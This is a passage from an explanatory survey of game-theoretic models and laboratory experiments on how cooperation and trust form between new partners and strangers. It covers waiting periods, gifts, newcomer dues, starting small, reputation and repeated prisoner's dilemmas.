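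With g = 1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.8. One round of waiting gives 0.81 on the left, which is slightly too much, and two rounds give 0.729. So new partners must wait two rounds, and a new player averages 0.9², or 0.81. With γ = 0.99 they also need two rounds, since one gives 0.9801, just above the limit of 0.98, and two give about 0.970. A new player then averages about 0.980. (Wolitzky states the average as γᵀ⁺¹, but that is the value of starting over as seen from the round before.)

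The same condition is easier to understand in total payoffs. Cheating gains g today, so starting over in the next round must reduce the cheater's total payoff from that round on by at least g/γ. When g is 1 and γ is 0.9, the required loss is 1.11. Missing one round of cooperation loses 1, which is slightly too little, and missing two loses 1.9, which is enough. As γ approaches 1, the required loss approaches g while the total payoff from a lifetime of cooperation keeps growing, so very patient players lose only a tiny share of that payoff by waiting.

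When γ is 0.9, the players don't need to wait two full rounds. If they can cooperate on a smaller scale, they can defect in the first round, cooperate at 88% of full stakes in the second, and cooperate fully after that. This reduces the loss from starting over to exactly 1.11 and raises a new player's average payoff to 0.889. Ghosh and Ray (2023) prove in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that no arrangement of this kind can do better, because a more attractive start would make cheating worthwhile. According to Wolitzky, Jan Eeckhout found that letting an irrelevant trait such as skin color determine how soon a new pair starts to cooperate can also shorten the wait.

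Always defecting and then leaving is also an equilibrium, but Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2005) show that it is not evolutionarily stable. Suppose a few players defect in the first round, stay if their partner stays, and then cooperate. They do as well as everyone else against partners who leave, and better when they meet each other, so their numbers can grow. Stable strategies in this model must start with a trust-building phase.

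### Gifts, searches and dues

Anything that makes starting a new relationship costly enough can replace the wait. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, show that exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust. In the example with γ = 0.9, the partners could cooperate at once if each first gave a gift that cost 1.11. The gifts must be worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver, because otherwise the exchange would cost the partners nothing overall and a cheater could start again without loss. Carmichael and Macleod therefore predict that people will choose gifts with little practical use. Wolitzky gives the example of exchanging wedding rings.

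Difficulty finding a new partner has the same effect. In the example, players can cooperate from the first round if someone without a partner has at most a 44% chance of finding one each round. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this idea in 1984 to explain how unemployment discourages workers from shirking. Conversely, improving life for people without partners can undermine cooperation, and Rachel Kranton argued that the growth of markets may have this effect.

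If only one side can cheat, low initial rewards can serve as the cost. Ghosh and Ray describe employers with enough bargaining power to make new workers serve a kind of unpaid apprenticeship, after which the workers receive the whole surplus. A worker who shirks and loses her job must start at the bottom again. This threat makes workers more trustworthy, so employers can give them more valuable work, and total output is higher than if workers had more bargaining power.

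Newcomers can also earn trust by taking a loss that directly benefits established players. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies an online community whose members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Punishing people with bad records is useless because they return as newcomers.

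Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes defect on them. If 10% of members leave each round (γ = 0.9), established members need to defect on newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer loses about 1.05 on average through these defections, or "dues", and recovers half of it over her lifetime by collecting dues from later newcomers. Her average payoff is about 0.947, compared with at most 0.889 when partners wait or exchange useless gifts. Dues lower payoffs less because much of what newcomers lose goes to other members, whereas waiting makes both partners worse off.

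Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better than their rule when the population is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable. The rule seems wasteful because it mistreats newcomers who have done nothing wrong. The community could instead mistreat newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated. But in a large population, somebody defects by mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would still nearly always be mistreated.

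Charging an entry fee for each name would avoid mistreating newcomers, but one fee may not suit everybody. Suppose money matters to a rich player only a hundredth as much as to a poor one. At 10% turnover, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop rich players from cheating and buying new names. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation, so she would never join. Friedman and Resnick propose instead that an intermediary give each person one certified pseudonym per community. Cryptography can keep even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Members would choose to use these names because others would distrust anyone who didn't.

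### Why partners would skip the wait

All the penalties that new partners impose on themselves have the same weakness, which is that each pair gains by skipping the penalty while other pairs keep it. If every other new pair waits two rounds, Ann and Bob can agree to cooperate immediately. They won't cheat each other, because a cheater would have to wait with the next partner. But every other pair can reason the same way, and once they all skip the wait, a cheater can start over without penalty and cooperation collapses. Pairs have the same reason to skip the useless gifts.

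In a solution first published in 1996, Ghosh and Ray assume that some people care only about the current round and always defect. According to Ray, these myopic people make cooperation possible because they make it harder to start a new relationship.

For example, let g = ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that only 30% of the people looking for a partner are patient. A patient player who cooperates with every new partner loses 1 to each myopic one she meets, so starting over lowers her total payoff by about 3.8. Cheating a new partner gains her 1 whether the partner is patient or myopic. But with probability 0.3 it also ends a potentially good relationship, so her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 × 3.8, or about 1.02. Since this is more than she gains, she prefers to cooperate in the first round.

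If players can only cooperate fully or not at all, this works in the example when between 1/6 and 1/3 of the people looking for a partner are patient. A smaller share makes the losses to myopic partners too large, while a larger share makes it too easy for a cheat to replace a lost partner. If 60% are patient, for instance, a player loses only 1.25 by starting over, and the expected loss from cheating a new partner falls to about 0.68.

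Lowering the stakes in the first round solves this problem. At 72% of full stakes, the gain from cheating a new partner is just small enough that patient players don't cheat. A pair can't agree to start with higher stakes, because each would then expect the other to cheat. Starting small is now in the partners' own interest, so they don't need a social custom to make them do it.

If more than two-thirds of players are patient, even this isn't enough. A player who starts over then loses less than the 1.11 needed to deter cheating in established relationships, and partners would skip any additional wait. A population with more trustworthy people may therefore cooperate less. Below this limit, Ghosh and Ray prove that the arrangement each pair would choose for itself is also the best one for patient players as a whole. Their proof assumes that some players are completely myopic and the rest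 are equally patient. When patience varies more widely, they conjecture that cooperation rises over several rounds before it levels off.

Cheats can have the same preferences as everyone else. In the example, equally patient people can settle into a state in which one-third of those looking for a partner are trustworthy and the rest always cheat and move on. Both groups get an average payoff of 2/3, so nobody gains by switching. Ghosh and Ray doubt that this would last, because two partners who are indifferent between cheating and cooperating could easily agree to cooperate.

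### Small stakes as a test

A myopic cheat fails even the smallest test because he takes any gain immediately. A patient cheat may behave well while the stakes are low and wait for a bigger opportunity. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) note this danger in *Building rational cooperation*, though they still found in a two-round experiment that it was best to start small.

In 1985, Joel Sobel studied a lender who doesn't know whether a borrower is a friend or an enemy, and found that the loans grow gradually in equilibrium. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyzes a similar game. In an example of such a game, a full-sized loan earns the lender and the borrower 1 each per round if the borrower repays it. If he defaults, the lender loses 20 and the relationship ends. All payoffs are proportional to the size of the loan. With δ = 0.9, full-sized loans that are always repaid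 are worth 10 to each of them. A good borrower would gain only 5 by defaulting on a full-sized loan, so he repays. A bad borrower would gain 20, so he will default sooner or later.

Suppose the lender thinks there is a 40% chance that the borrower is bad. If she makes full-sized loans immediately, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she would rather not lend.

She could start with a quarter-sized loan, on which a default costs her only 5. But a bad borrower who expects the loan to double in the next round won't default yet. Defaulting now gains him 5, while repaying and defaulting in the next round is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.25. In general, if the current loan is a fraction a of full size and the next is b, he is willing to default now only if

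20a ≥ a + 0.9 × 20b,

which means that b can be at most about 5.6% larger than a. At that rate, the loans take 26 rounds to reach full size. If a bad borrower defaults at the first opportunity, the lender can expect a total of about 0.6. The small early loans make the relationship worthwhile, but only because later loans grow slowly.

Renegotiation upsets this plan. Once the borrower repays the first loan, the lender knows that he is good, and both would gain by moving to full-sized loans right away. A bad borrower who foresees this will repay the first loan too, since defaulting on a full-sized loan in the next round is worth 18 to him today. The lender then can't tell from the first repayment whether the borrower is good or bad.

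The lender can keep her caution credible if bad borrowers reveal themselves gradually. Suppose the loans start at 58% of full size and grow by 5.6% a round, reaching full size in round 11. A bad borrower is indifferent about which of these rounds to default in, so he can choose at random. If the overall chance of a default is about 4.5% in each of the 11 rounds, the lender slightly more than breaks even in every round, and only good borrowers remain afterwards. Until then, she doubts the borrower enough that she would lose by jumping straight to full-sized loans. She can expect a total of about 2.1 from lending this way.

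Spreading defaults out also explains why starting small can work even when the lender is very pessimistic. If bad borrowers are more common, she can start with smaller loans and raise them more slowly to keep the risk of default in each round low. Joel Watson proved a similar result for two partners who are each unsure whether the other is good. If both are good, they can eventually cooperate fully, however pessimistic they are at first. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), Watson also found that a strong renegotiation condition selects a single equilibrium, in which the partners start small.

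Watson's earlier work assumes a schedule of stakes that the partners follow. Hua and Watson instead let one player choose the stakes in each round and change her plan as she learns. They also allow for many types of bad partner, some more tempted to cheat than others. A borrower who would gain only 12 by defaulting on a full-sized loan will wait if the next loan is more than about 1.9% larger, so the most tempted borrowers default first. As they drop out, the loans must grow more slowly in percentage terms to get the remaining bad borrowers to reveal themselves.

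Several schedules can survive renegotiation in Hua and Watson's model, but they become nearly identical as the rounds get shorter. In the limit, the stakes start small and gradually rise to their maximum, whatever the mix of types. This prediction depends on giving the player who sets the stakes full power to change the plan.

### Trust as a running score

Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, take a different approach, in which trust is a score that everyone can see. In each round, a "trust builder" decides whether to send a costly signal of trustworthiness, such as a guarantee. The trust score T, between 0 and 1, then changes to

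λT + (1 − λ)s,

where s is 1 if he signals and 0 if he doesn't, and λ measures how much the past counts. The other player trusts him whenever T reaches a threshold θ. If θ is 0.5 and he signals in every round starting from a score of 0, he earns her trust after one round when λ is 0.3 and after seven when λ is 0.9.

Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman argue that it is optimal for her to wait until the score is high enough, and for him to stop signaling once it is. Neither conclusion follows from the payoffs in their model. She gains if she trusts him while he signals and gets 0 otherwise, so she can't lose by trusting him and has no reason to wait. If he signals and she trusts him, he gets a benefit that exceeds the cost of the signal. He gets 0 whenever he doesn't signal, so he should keep signaling when trust is high. He also gains nothing by betraying her, so the model lacks the temptation that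 makes trust difficult.

They also claim to prove that the trust score can't be equivalent to a belief about a fixed hidden type, as in the standard models of reputation. A simple example contradicts this. Suppose she believes that he is one of two commitment types, reliable or unreliable, and let T be the probability she assigns to the reliable one. She expects the reliable type to signal with probability λT + 1 − λ and the unreliable type with probability λT. With λ = 0.6 and T = 0.5, these probabilities are 70% and 30%. If he signals, Bayes' rule raises T to 0.7, and if he doesn't, it lowers T to 0.3. The formula for the trust score gives the same numbers, and it agrees with Bayes' rule for every λ and every starting score strictly between 0 and 1.

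## Laboratory experiments with fixed partners

Laboratory experiments can test the common assumption that patient players settle on the equilibrium that is best for them. The experimenter sets g, ℓ and δ, which are hard to observe in a real market.

### Running a game with no fixed end

In a typical experiment, each subject plays the prisoner's dilemma by computer with an anonymous partner. After every round, a random draw determines whether the pair plays another, and everyone knows that the probability of continuing is δ. When the game ends, the subjects get new partners and start again. Each complete repeated game is called a supergame, and a subject may play dozens of them in an hour. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978.

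Subjects usually receive the sum of their payoffs from all rounds, which gives them the same incentives as discounting if they care only about their expected earnings. Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues tested this condition by paying some subjects only for the last round. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹, so each round has the same relative weight as when all rounds are paid. The payment rule should therefore matter only to people who dislike or enjoy risk, and subjects behaved similarly under both rules.

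Reinhard Selten and colleagues objected that no experiment can last forever. If subjects were certain that it would end by some date, they could reason backwards from that date and defect throughout. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that if people reasoned this way, cooperation should drop towards the end of sessions, but it doesn't. Most subjects also understand the random stopping rule. When Dal Bó asked how many rounds to expect, the average guess was 1.96 for δ = 1/2 and 3.81 for δ = 3/4, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4. Still, subjects may doubt the exact value of δ, so comparisons between treatments (combinations of g, ℓ and δ) are more reliable than tests of a precise threshold.

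Laboratory experiments leave out much of what matters in a real partnership. Most subjects are university students, and the stakes are small. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), subjects earned $25.95 on average, and in two of the six treatments mutual cooperation paid each of them only nine cents a round more than mutual defection. Because δ is the chance of another round within the same hour, the experiments don't test whether people will wait months for a reward. Subjects also know the payoffs and usually can't talk to their partner, leave or choose someone else. The results are therefore a better guide to how cooperation responds to g, ℓ and δ than to how often two traders would cooperate.

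### Cooperation depends on experience

Roth and Murnighan found only a modest effect of repetition. As δ rose from 0.105 to 0.895, cooperation in the first round rose from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played just one supergame in each treatment, so they had little chance to learn.

Later experimenters let people play many supergames. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 32 treatments, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They focused on the first round of each supergame, because supergames differ in length and later moves depend on earlier ones. Papers that one or both of them co-wrote supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

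They used these data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced subjects. In the first supergame, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases predicted cooperation from 49% to 62%. The same change increases it from 30% to 69% in the seventh supergame and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. People start out cooperating at fairly similar rates in all these games and then learn to treat them differently.

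The equilibrium condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) also affects cooperation more as subjects gain experience. In the first supergame, 51% of subjects cooperated in the first round when an equilibrium could support mutual cooperation, and 34% did when none could. By the seventh supergame, the figures were 49% and 14%. The gap widened because fewer subjects cooperated when no equilibrium could support it.

The theory also implies that a game with a random end should support more cooperation than one of the same average length with a known end. Dal Bó found this in the prisoner's dilemma, and Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found it in a trust game once subjects were experienced. In a public-goods experiment, however, Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues found no difference in average contributions, though contributions fell more steeply when the end was known.

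### Why being an equilibrium is not enough

About half of experienced subjects defect in the first round even when cooperation is an equilibrium. One reason is strategic uncertainty, or doubt about which strategy the other player is using. The equilibrium threshold does not account for this doubt, but a player whose partner might always defect also has to consider ℓ, the loss from cooperating when the other player defects.

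Suppose she thinks he uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If she uses grim trigger herself, she gets 1/(1 − δ) against the first kind of partner and loses ℓ once against the second. If she always defects, she gets 1 + g against the first and 0 against the second. Grim trigger is at least as good for her if

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Solving for p shows how confident she must be:

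p ≥ ℓ / (1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g + ℓ).

With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, the right-hand side is 1/(4 − 2 + 1), or one third. If she assigns that probability to her partner playing the cooperative strategy, either strategy gives her an expected total payoff of 2/3. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the required probability rises to two thirds.

Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for someone who thinks the two strategies are equally likely. John Harsanyi and Selten developed the concept for games with several equilibria. Setting p to 1/2 in the first inequality gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ, or

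δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the running example, this threshold is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for equilibrium.

The six treatments of the 2011 experiment show the effect of strategic uncertainty. For each treatment, the table lists how confident a player had to be for cooperation to be worthwhile, calculated from the formula above, and the estimated share of subjects who always defected.

| δ | g | ℓ | Confidence needed | Always defected |
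|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Not an equilibrium | 91% |
| 3/4 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 81% | 66% |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 72% | 76% |
| 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 38% | 49% |
| 3/4 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 27% | 11% |
| 3/4 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 16% | 0% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six treatments, but most subjects always defected in the two where it wasn't risk dominant.

*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) finds the same pattern in a larger data set of 161 sessions with 2,612 participants. Across all rounds, people cooperated 10.5% of the time when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, 18.6% when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6% when it was both. Making cooperation an equilibrium thus increases it only a little unless it is also risk dominant.

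Even risk dominance doesn't guarantee that most people will cooperate. Cooperation was risk dominant in two of the pooled treatments with δ = 7/8. When g and ℓ were both 1/3, a player needed to be only 5% sure that her partner would cooperate, and 86% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame. When g was 1/2 and ℓ was 3.5, she needed to be 35% sure, and no more than 35% cooperated.

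A measure of degree therefore predicts better than a yes-or-no condition. Two such measures are the confidence a player needs to cooperate and the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette couldn't tell which predicted better, because the two were almost perfectly correlated in the treatments that experimenters had chosen. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder got slightly better predictions from the second, which by itself reduced the average squared error by 63% compared with predicting the same level of cooperation for every session.

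### Playing against a known strategy

If doubt about the partner were the only obstacle, people should play almost perfectly without it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this with 100 students, who each played 24 supergames against a computer program. The students knew that the program used grim trigger, and in each round they saw a reminder on screen of what it would do next. With g = 1, the best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 1/2 and always defect if it was below.

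Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much stronger response to δ than in experiments with human partners. Yet only two of the 100 students played optimally throughout. About half cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which could only lose them money because the program never cooperated again after a defection. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping". It doesn't pay on average, since the chance of another round is always the same.

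Students who scored better on a test of careful reasoning earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but they were also more likely to snipe. Strategic uncertainty therefore explains only part of the shortfall in cooperation. When someone in an ordinary experiment defects after several rounds of mutual cooperation, she may be guessing that the game is about to end rather than losing trust in her partner.

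A computer opponent also removes most reasons for altruism. Altruism seems to matter little between human partners either, as long as cooperation is an equilibrium. Anna Dreber and colleagues compared subjects' play with their generosity in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another. More generous subjects cooperated more, but only when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let subjects choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Subjects cooperated less if it was the last, which suggests they had been cooperating to influence their partner's later moves.

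### The strategies people use

Two partners who cooperate in every round might each be using grim trigger, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, because these strategies differ only after a defection. A cooperation rate therefore doesn't show how people respond to defection. To distinguish the strategies, Dal Bó and Fréchette combine each subject's choices from many supergames. They start with a list of possible strategies and assume everyone follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. They then find the mix of strategies and the rate of mistakes that make the observed choices most likely.

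Three strategies, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, account for most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, and for at least 70% in 11 of them. The results were similar when researchers instead asked subjects to write down a complete strategy. People therefore back up cooperation with punishment, as the theory supposes. But tit-for-tat is common even though it is hardly ever subgame perfect, so many subjects use threats that a rational player wouldn't carry out.

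The method can give misleading estimates if the list omits a popular strategy, because it then attributes that strategy's share to a similar one. Yves Breitmoser argues that after the first round, many experienced subjects cooperate with a probability that depends on what both players did in the round before, rather than following a fixed rule. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, subjects cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation, 5% after mutual defection and about a third of the time when only one player had cooperated.

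Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies (always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting) exactly match 84% of experienced play in supergames of more than one round. This is a weak test in short games, because in a two-round supergame three of the four possible sequences of moves match at least one of the five strategies, whatever the partner does. They report 79% for supergames of more than two rounds, which is stronger evidence. Fixed strategies describe most individual sequences well, while Breitmoser's probabilities are better for predicting how much a whole group will cooperate.

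### When moves go wrong by accident

In the experiments so far, subjects see exactly what their partner chose. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added mistakes in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Their 384 subjects played with δ = 7/8, and in most treatments the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Subjects knew this but saw only the move that was carried out, not the one their partner had chosen.

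At that error rate, two people who both try to cooperate will see at least one defection in 23% of rounds. Grim trigger would end cooperation after about four rounds on average, and tit-for-tat would often get stuck in retaliation.

Most cooperative subjects dealt with this by being slow to punish. In the treatments with the highest gains from cooperation, subjects kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with a rate of 1/8. They also forgave more when there were errors. After punishing a defector, they went back to cooperating in the next round 19% of the time without errors, 47% with an error rate of 1/16 and 32% with a rate of 1/8. In the post-experiment survey, many explained that they had taken the first defection for an accident.

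The estimated strategies fit this account. Common ones included tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three bad rounds. A partner who cooperates only every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats without triggering retaliation. But errors can make some tolerant strategies more credible. The version of grim trigger that waits for two bad rounds isn't an equilibrium without errors, because a player can safely defect once. With errors, a deliberate defection is risky, because an accident in the next round could end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this risk makes the strategy an equilibrium in their treatment with an error rate of 1/8 and the highest gains from cooperation.

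Subjects cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds in the noisy treatments where a cooperative equilibrium existed, and in 32% where none did. Risk dominance predicted cooperation less well than in games without errors. When calculated using tit-for-tat, it implied a large jump in cooperation between the second- and third-lowest of the four levels of gains from cooperation, but the largest jump came between the lowest two. FORRT's online register of replications has an entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, that lists one replication of the study, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

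Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti ran a related experiment that bears on the objection that partners would renegotiate a punishment that hurts them both. Pairs of subjects chose how much effort to put into a joint project and saw only whether it succeeded. When the experimenters added a medium level of effort, the highest effort that a renegotiation-proof equilibrium could support fell from high to medium. Subjects hardly ever chose medium effort, so they didn't limit themselves to renegotiation-proof agreements. But forgiving strategies were more common in the treatments where the theory predicted short punishments.

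### Playing with a known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation when everyone knows which round is last, yet people in experiments with a known last round often cooperate. Earlier studies disagreed on whether they learn to stop cooperating. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalyzed the data from five of those studies and ran a new experiment in which subjects played up to 30 supergames of four or eight rounds.

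They started from the same question about confidence. In a game of H rounds, two players who both use grim trigger get H each, so a player needs to believe that her partner uses it with a probability of at least

ℓ / (H − 1 − g + ℓ).

This is the formula for a random end, with the fixed length H in place of the average length 1/(1 − δ). With g = ℓ = 1, the answer for a four-round game is again one third. (Neither strategy is optimal here, since someone facing grim trigger would do better to defect in the last round.)

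Longer games might produce more cooperation because people struggle to reason back through many rounds, or because there is more to gain. To separate the two explanations, Embrey and colleagues compared an eight-round game that had a strong temptation to defect with a four-round game that had a weaker one. They chose the payoffs so that cooperating required the same confidence in one's partner in both games, a little over 40%. The share of subjects who cooperated in the first round was mostly between 40% and 60% in each game, with no significant overall difference. The number of steps of reasoning therefore seems to have little effect on whether people start by cooperating.

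The earlier studies disagreed because subjects change how they play as they gain experience. Inexperienced subjects often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, more and more of them adopt a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round or until someone defects, and defecting from then on. As they settle on a threshold, they defect less in the early rounds, so a researcher who measures the average round of first defection may conclude that cooperation is growing.

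At the same time, the thresholds move earlier. The best reply to someone who will start defecting in round 7 is to start in round 6, and backward induction repeats this step. In the eight-round game with the weaker temptation, cooperation lasted about six rounds at first and four or five in later supergames. But first-round cooperation was still close to 90% at the end of the experiment. Simulations based on the subjects' estimated learning suggest that some cooperation would survive for a very long time where conditions favor it. Backward induction thus describes the direction in which people learn, but it predicts their behavior poorly in any session of realistic length.

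### Learning from one partner to the next

People apply what they learned with their last partner when they play with a new one. In the pooled data, a subject is about 12 percentage points more likely to begin by cooperating if her previous partner began that way. She is also about 6 points more likely to do so if the previous supergame lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. The length is random, but a longer game gives her more time to benefit from cooperation.

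Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a learning model with only six parameters. It assumes that experience changes only how a person plays the first round of a supergame. After that, everyone behaves alike. They almost always cooperate after mutual cooperation, almost never do after mutual defection, and do so about 36% of the time after a mismatch. The probability of cooperating in the first round is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with

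x = −0.27 + 1.29 × (δ − risk-dominance threshold) + experience.

Experience starts at 0. After each supergame, the player multiplies her total payoff by 0.18. She adds the result to her experience if she began by cooperating, and subtracts it if she began by defecting.

Suppose g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8, the risk-dominance threshold. A new player cooperates with probability 43%. If she and her first partner cooperate for five rounds, she earns 5 and the probability rises to 66%. If she instead defects on a cooperator and both defect afterwards, she earns 3 and the probability falls to 31%.

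The researchers tested the model on sessions that they hadn't used to estimate it. It reduced the average squared error by 73% compared with a constant prediction, about the same as the best machine-learning method they tried. On treatments unlike those used for estimation, the model reduced the error by 80% and the machine-learning method by 73%. Models in which people learn which fixed strategy to use predicted less well, and adding more complicated learning hardly helped.

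The model also explains why risk dominance matters. When δ is more than 0.15 above the threshold, people who begin by cooperating tend to earn more than those who begin by defecting, so cooperation grows over the session. When δ is below the threshold, those who begin by cooperating earn less, and cooperation declines. In between, the two groups earn about the same on average, and cooperation shows no clear trend. The running example with δ = 0.75 falls in this middle range.

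In the middle range, chance can determine how much a group cooperates. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 people in a game with δ = 1/2, g = 0.09 and ℓ = 0.57. After 10,000 supergames, cooperation rates in the middle 90% of groups ranged from zero to 79%. Every simulated player followed the same rule, so the groups differed only in their random moves, pairings and game lengths. Most experiments run only a few sessions of each treatment, so in games like this a difference between two treatments may be due to chance.

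## Laboratory experiments on trust, reputation and strangers

Experiments in which subjects keep the same human partner and the same payoffs throughout a supergame can't test whether a hidden honest type matters, whether strangers can enforce cooperation or whether it helps to start small. Other experiments have tested these parts of the theory directly, and most of them use a trust game, where only the trustee is tempted to cheat.

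### Borrowers with a reputation to protect

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had subjects play an eight-round lending game. In each round, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and if the lender did, the borrower either repaid it or reneged. Borrowers usually earned more by reneging. To create the honest type that theorists assume, the experimenters set a small probability that a borrower would instead have payoffs that made repaying more attractive.

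To see what the theory predicts, suppose an investor gains 1 if the trustee returns her money and loses 1 if he keeps it. The trustee gets 1 for returning it and 2 for keeping it. The game lasts eight rounds, and 10% of trustees always return the money.

In the last round, a selfish trustee keeps the money, so it is worth investing only if the trustee's reputation (the probability that he is honest) is at least 1/2. One round earlier, 1/4 is enough, because a selfish trustee will then return the money often enough to make investing worthwhile. The required reputation halves with each earlier round. A selfish trustee therefore returns the money for certain in the first four rounds and then randomizes. If investors keep trusting him, he returns it with probability 78% in round five, 43% in round six and 33% in round seven, and keeps it in round eight. Each return in rounds five to seven raises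 his reputation just enough to make the next investor indifferent between investing and not investing.

After many repetitions, subjects' behavior roughly fitted this kind of pattern, but borrowers repaid more often than predicted and continued repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this if lenders had a "homemade" prior, a belief that there was an extra 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay, on top of the probability set by the experimenters. In the example, raising the share of honest trustees from 10% to 27% makes a selfish trustee repay for certain in six rounds instead of four.

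They chose the extra 17% to fit the data, so it needed a separate test. Later experimenters found similar behavior with the same parameters. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, subjects responded systematically in a direction the theory didn't predict, and homemade priors of this kind couldn't explain the difference.

The theory predicts a response to such changes that few people would have by instinct. A selfish trustee randomizes to keep investors indifferent, so a stronger temptation to cheat shouldn't change how often he cheats. Instead, investors must become more willing to trust him after a repayment, or he would stop repaying. In the example, they should invest half the time in the final rounds if keeping the money pays him 2, and three-quarters of the time if it pays him 4.

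The equilibrium also describes groups better than individuals. In prisoner's dilemmas with a known end, average cooperation starts high and then falls, as it would if people were building reputations. But Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in 1996 that only 25% of their subjects played in a way that fit this explanation.

### Trust games with a fixed partner

*Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions* (Engle-Warnick and Slonim, 2006) compares trust games with random and known ends. In each round, both players started with 40 cents. If the investor sent her money, the trustee could return enough to leave each of them with 60 cents, or keep everything, which gave him $1.20 and her nothing. In four sessions of 14 subjects, everyone played 20 supergames with δ = 0.8 and then 20 that lasted exactly five rounds. A trustee who keeps the money gains 60 cents once and loses 20 cents in every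 later round, so honesty is rational for him only if δ is at least 0.75. The δ of 0.8 in the random-end games was therefore just high enough to make cooperation possible.

In those games, about 70% of the investors' supergames matched a simple rule of investing until the trustee keeps the money, then never investing again. This is the credible threat from the theory. When the last round was known, both sides tended to stop cooperating near the end, and they stopped earlier with experience. Nearly all the strategies that Engle-Warnick and Slonim inferred were best replies to some strategy used by the other side.

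Trustees' behavior fit the theory less well. Even when the end was random, they became less likely to return the money as a supergame went on, although the chance of another round never changed. The round number predicted their choices better than the investor's earlier behavior did. Every subject also played the five-round games last, when they had more experience, which weakens the comparison between the two kinds of game.

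### Strangers who know nothing about each other

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether fear of contagion can lead strangers to cooperate. Their prisoner's dilemma had g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, and subjects played in groups of 6 or 14. In some sessions, each subject kept the same partner for a whole supergame. In others, the computer drew a new anonymous partner every round.

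Contagion should be a strong deterrent under these conditions. In a group of six who all use the contagion strategy, a player who starts defecting can expect a total payoff of about 4.5, compared with 10 for cooperating. Duffy and Ochs chose payoffs for which full cooperation was an equilibrium even in groups of 14. After every round, the computer displayed the random number that decided whether play continued. Subjects could have used this number as a public signal to end a wave of defection, as in Ellison's theory.

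In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, subjects at first cooperated about equally often with fixed and changing partners. Over time, those with fixed partners learned to cooperate and those with changing partners learned to defect. When a cooperative group switched from fixed to changing partners, cooperation broke down immediately. Cooperation recovered easily when a group switched the other way, so the matching was responsible, not the people. Some subjects with changing partners were willing to cooperate if others did, and some tried to coax their group into cooperating but failed.

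Strategic uncertainty is a plausible explanation. Someone with a fixed partner has to trust only one person, while under contagion a single defector can end cooperation in the whole group. If each of the other five members is independently 80% likely to start by cooperating, the chance that all of them do is only 33%.

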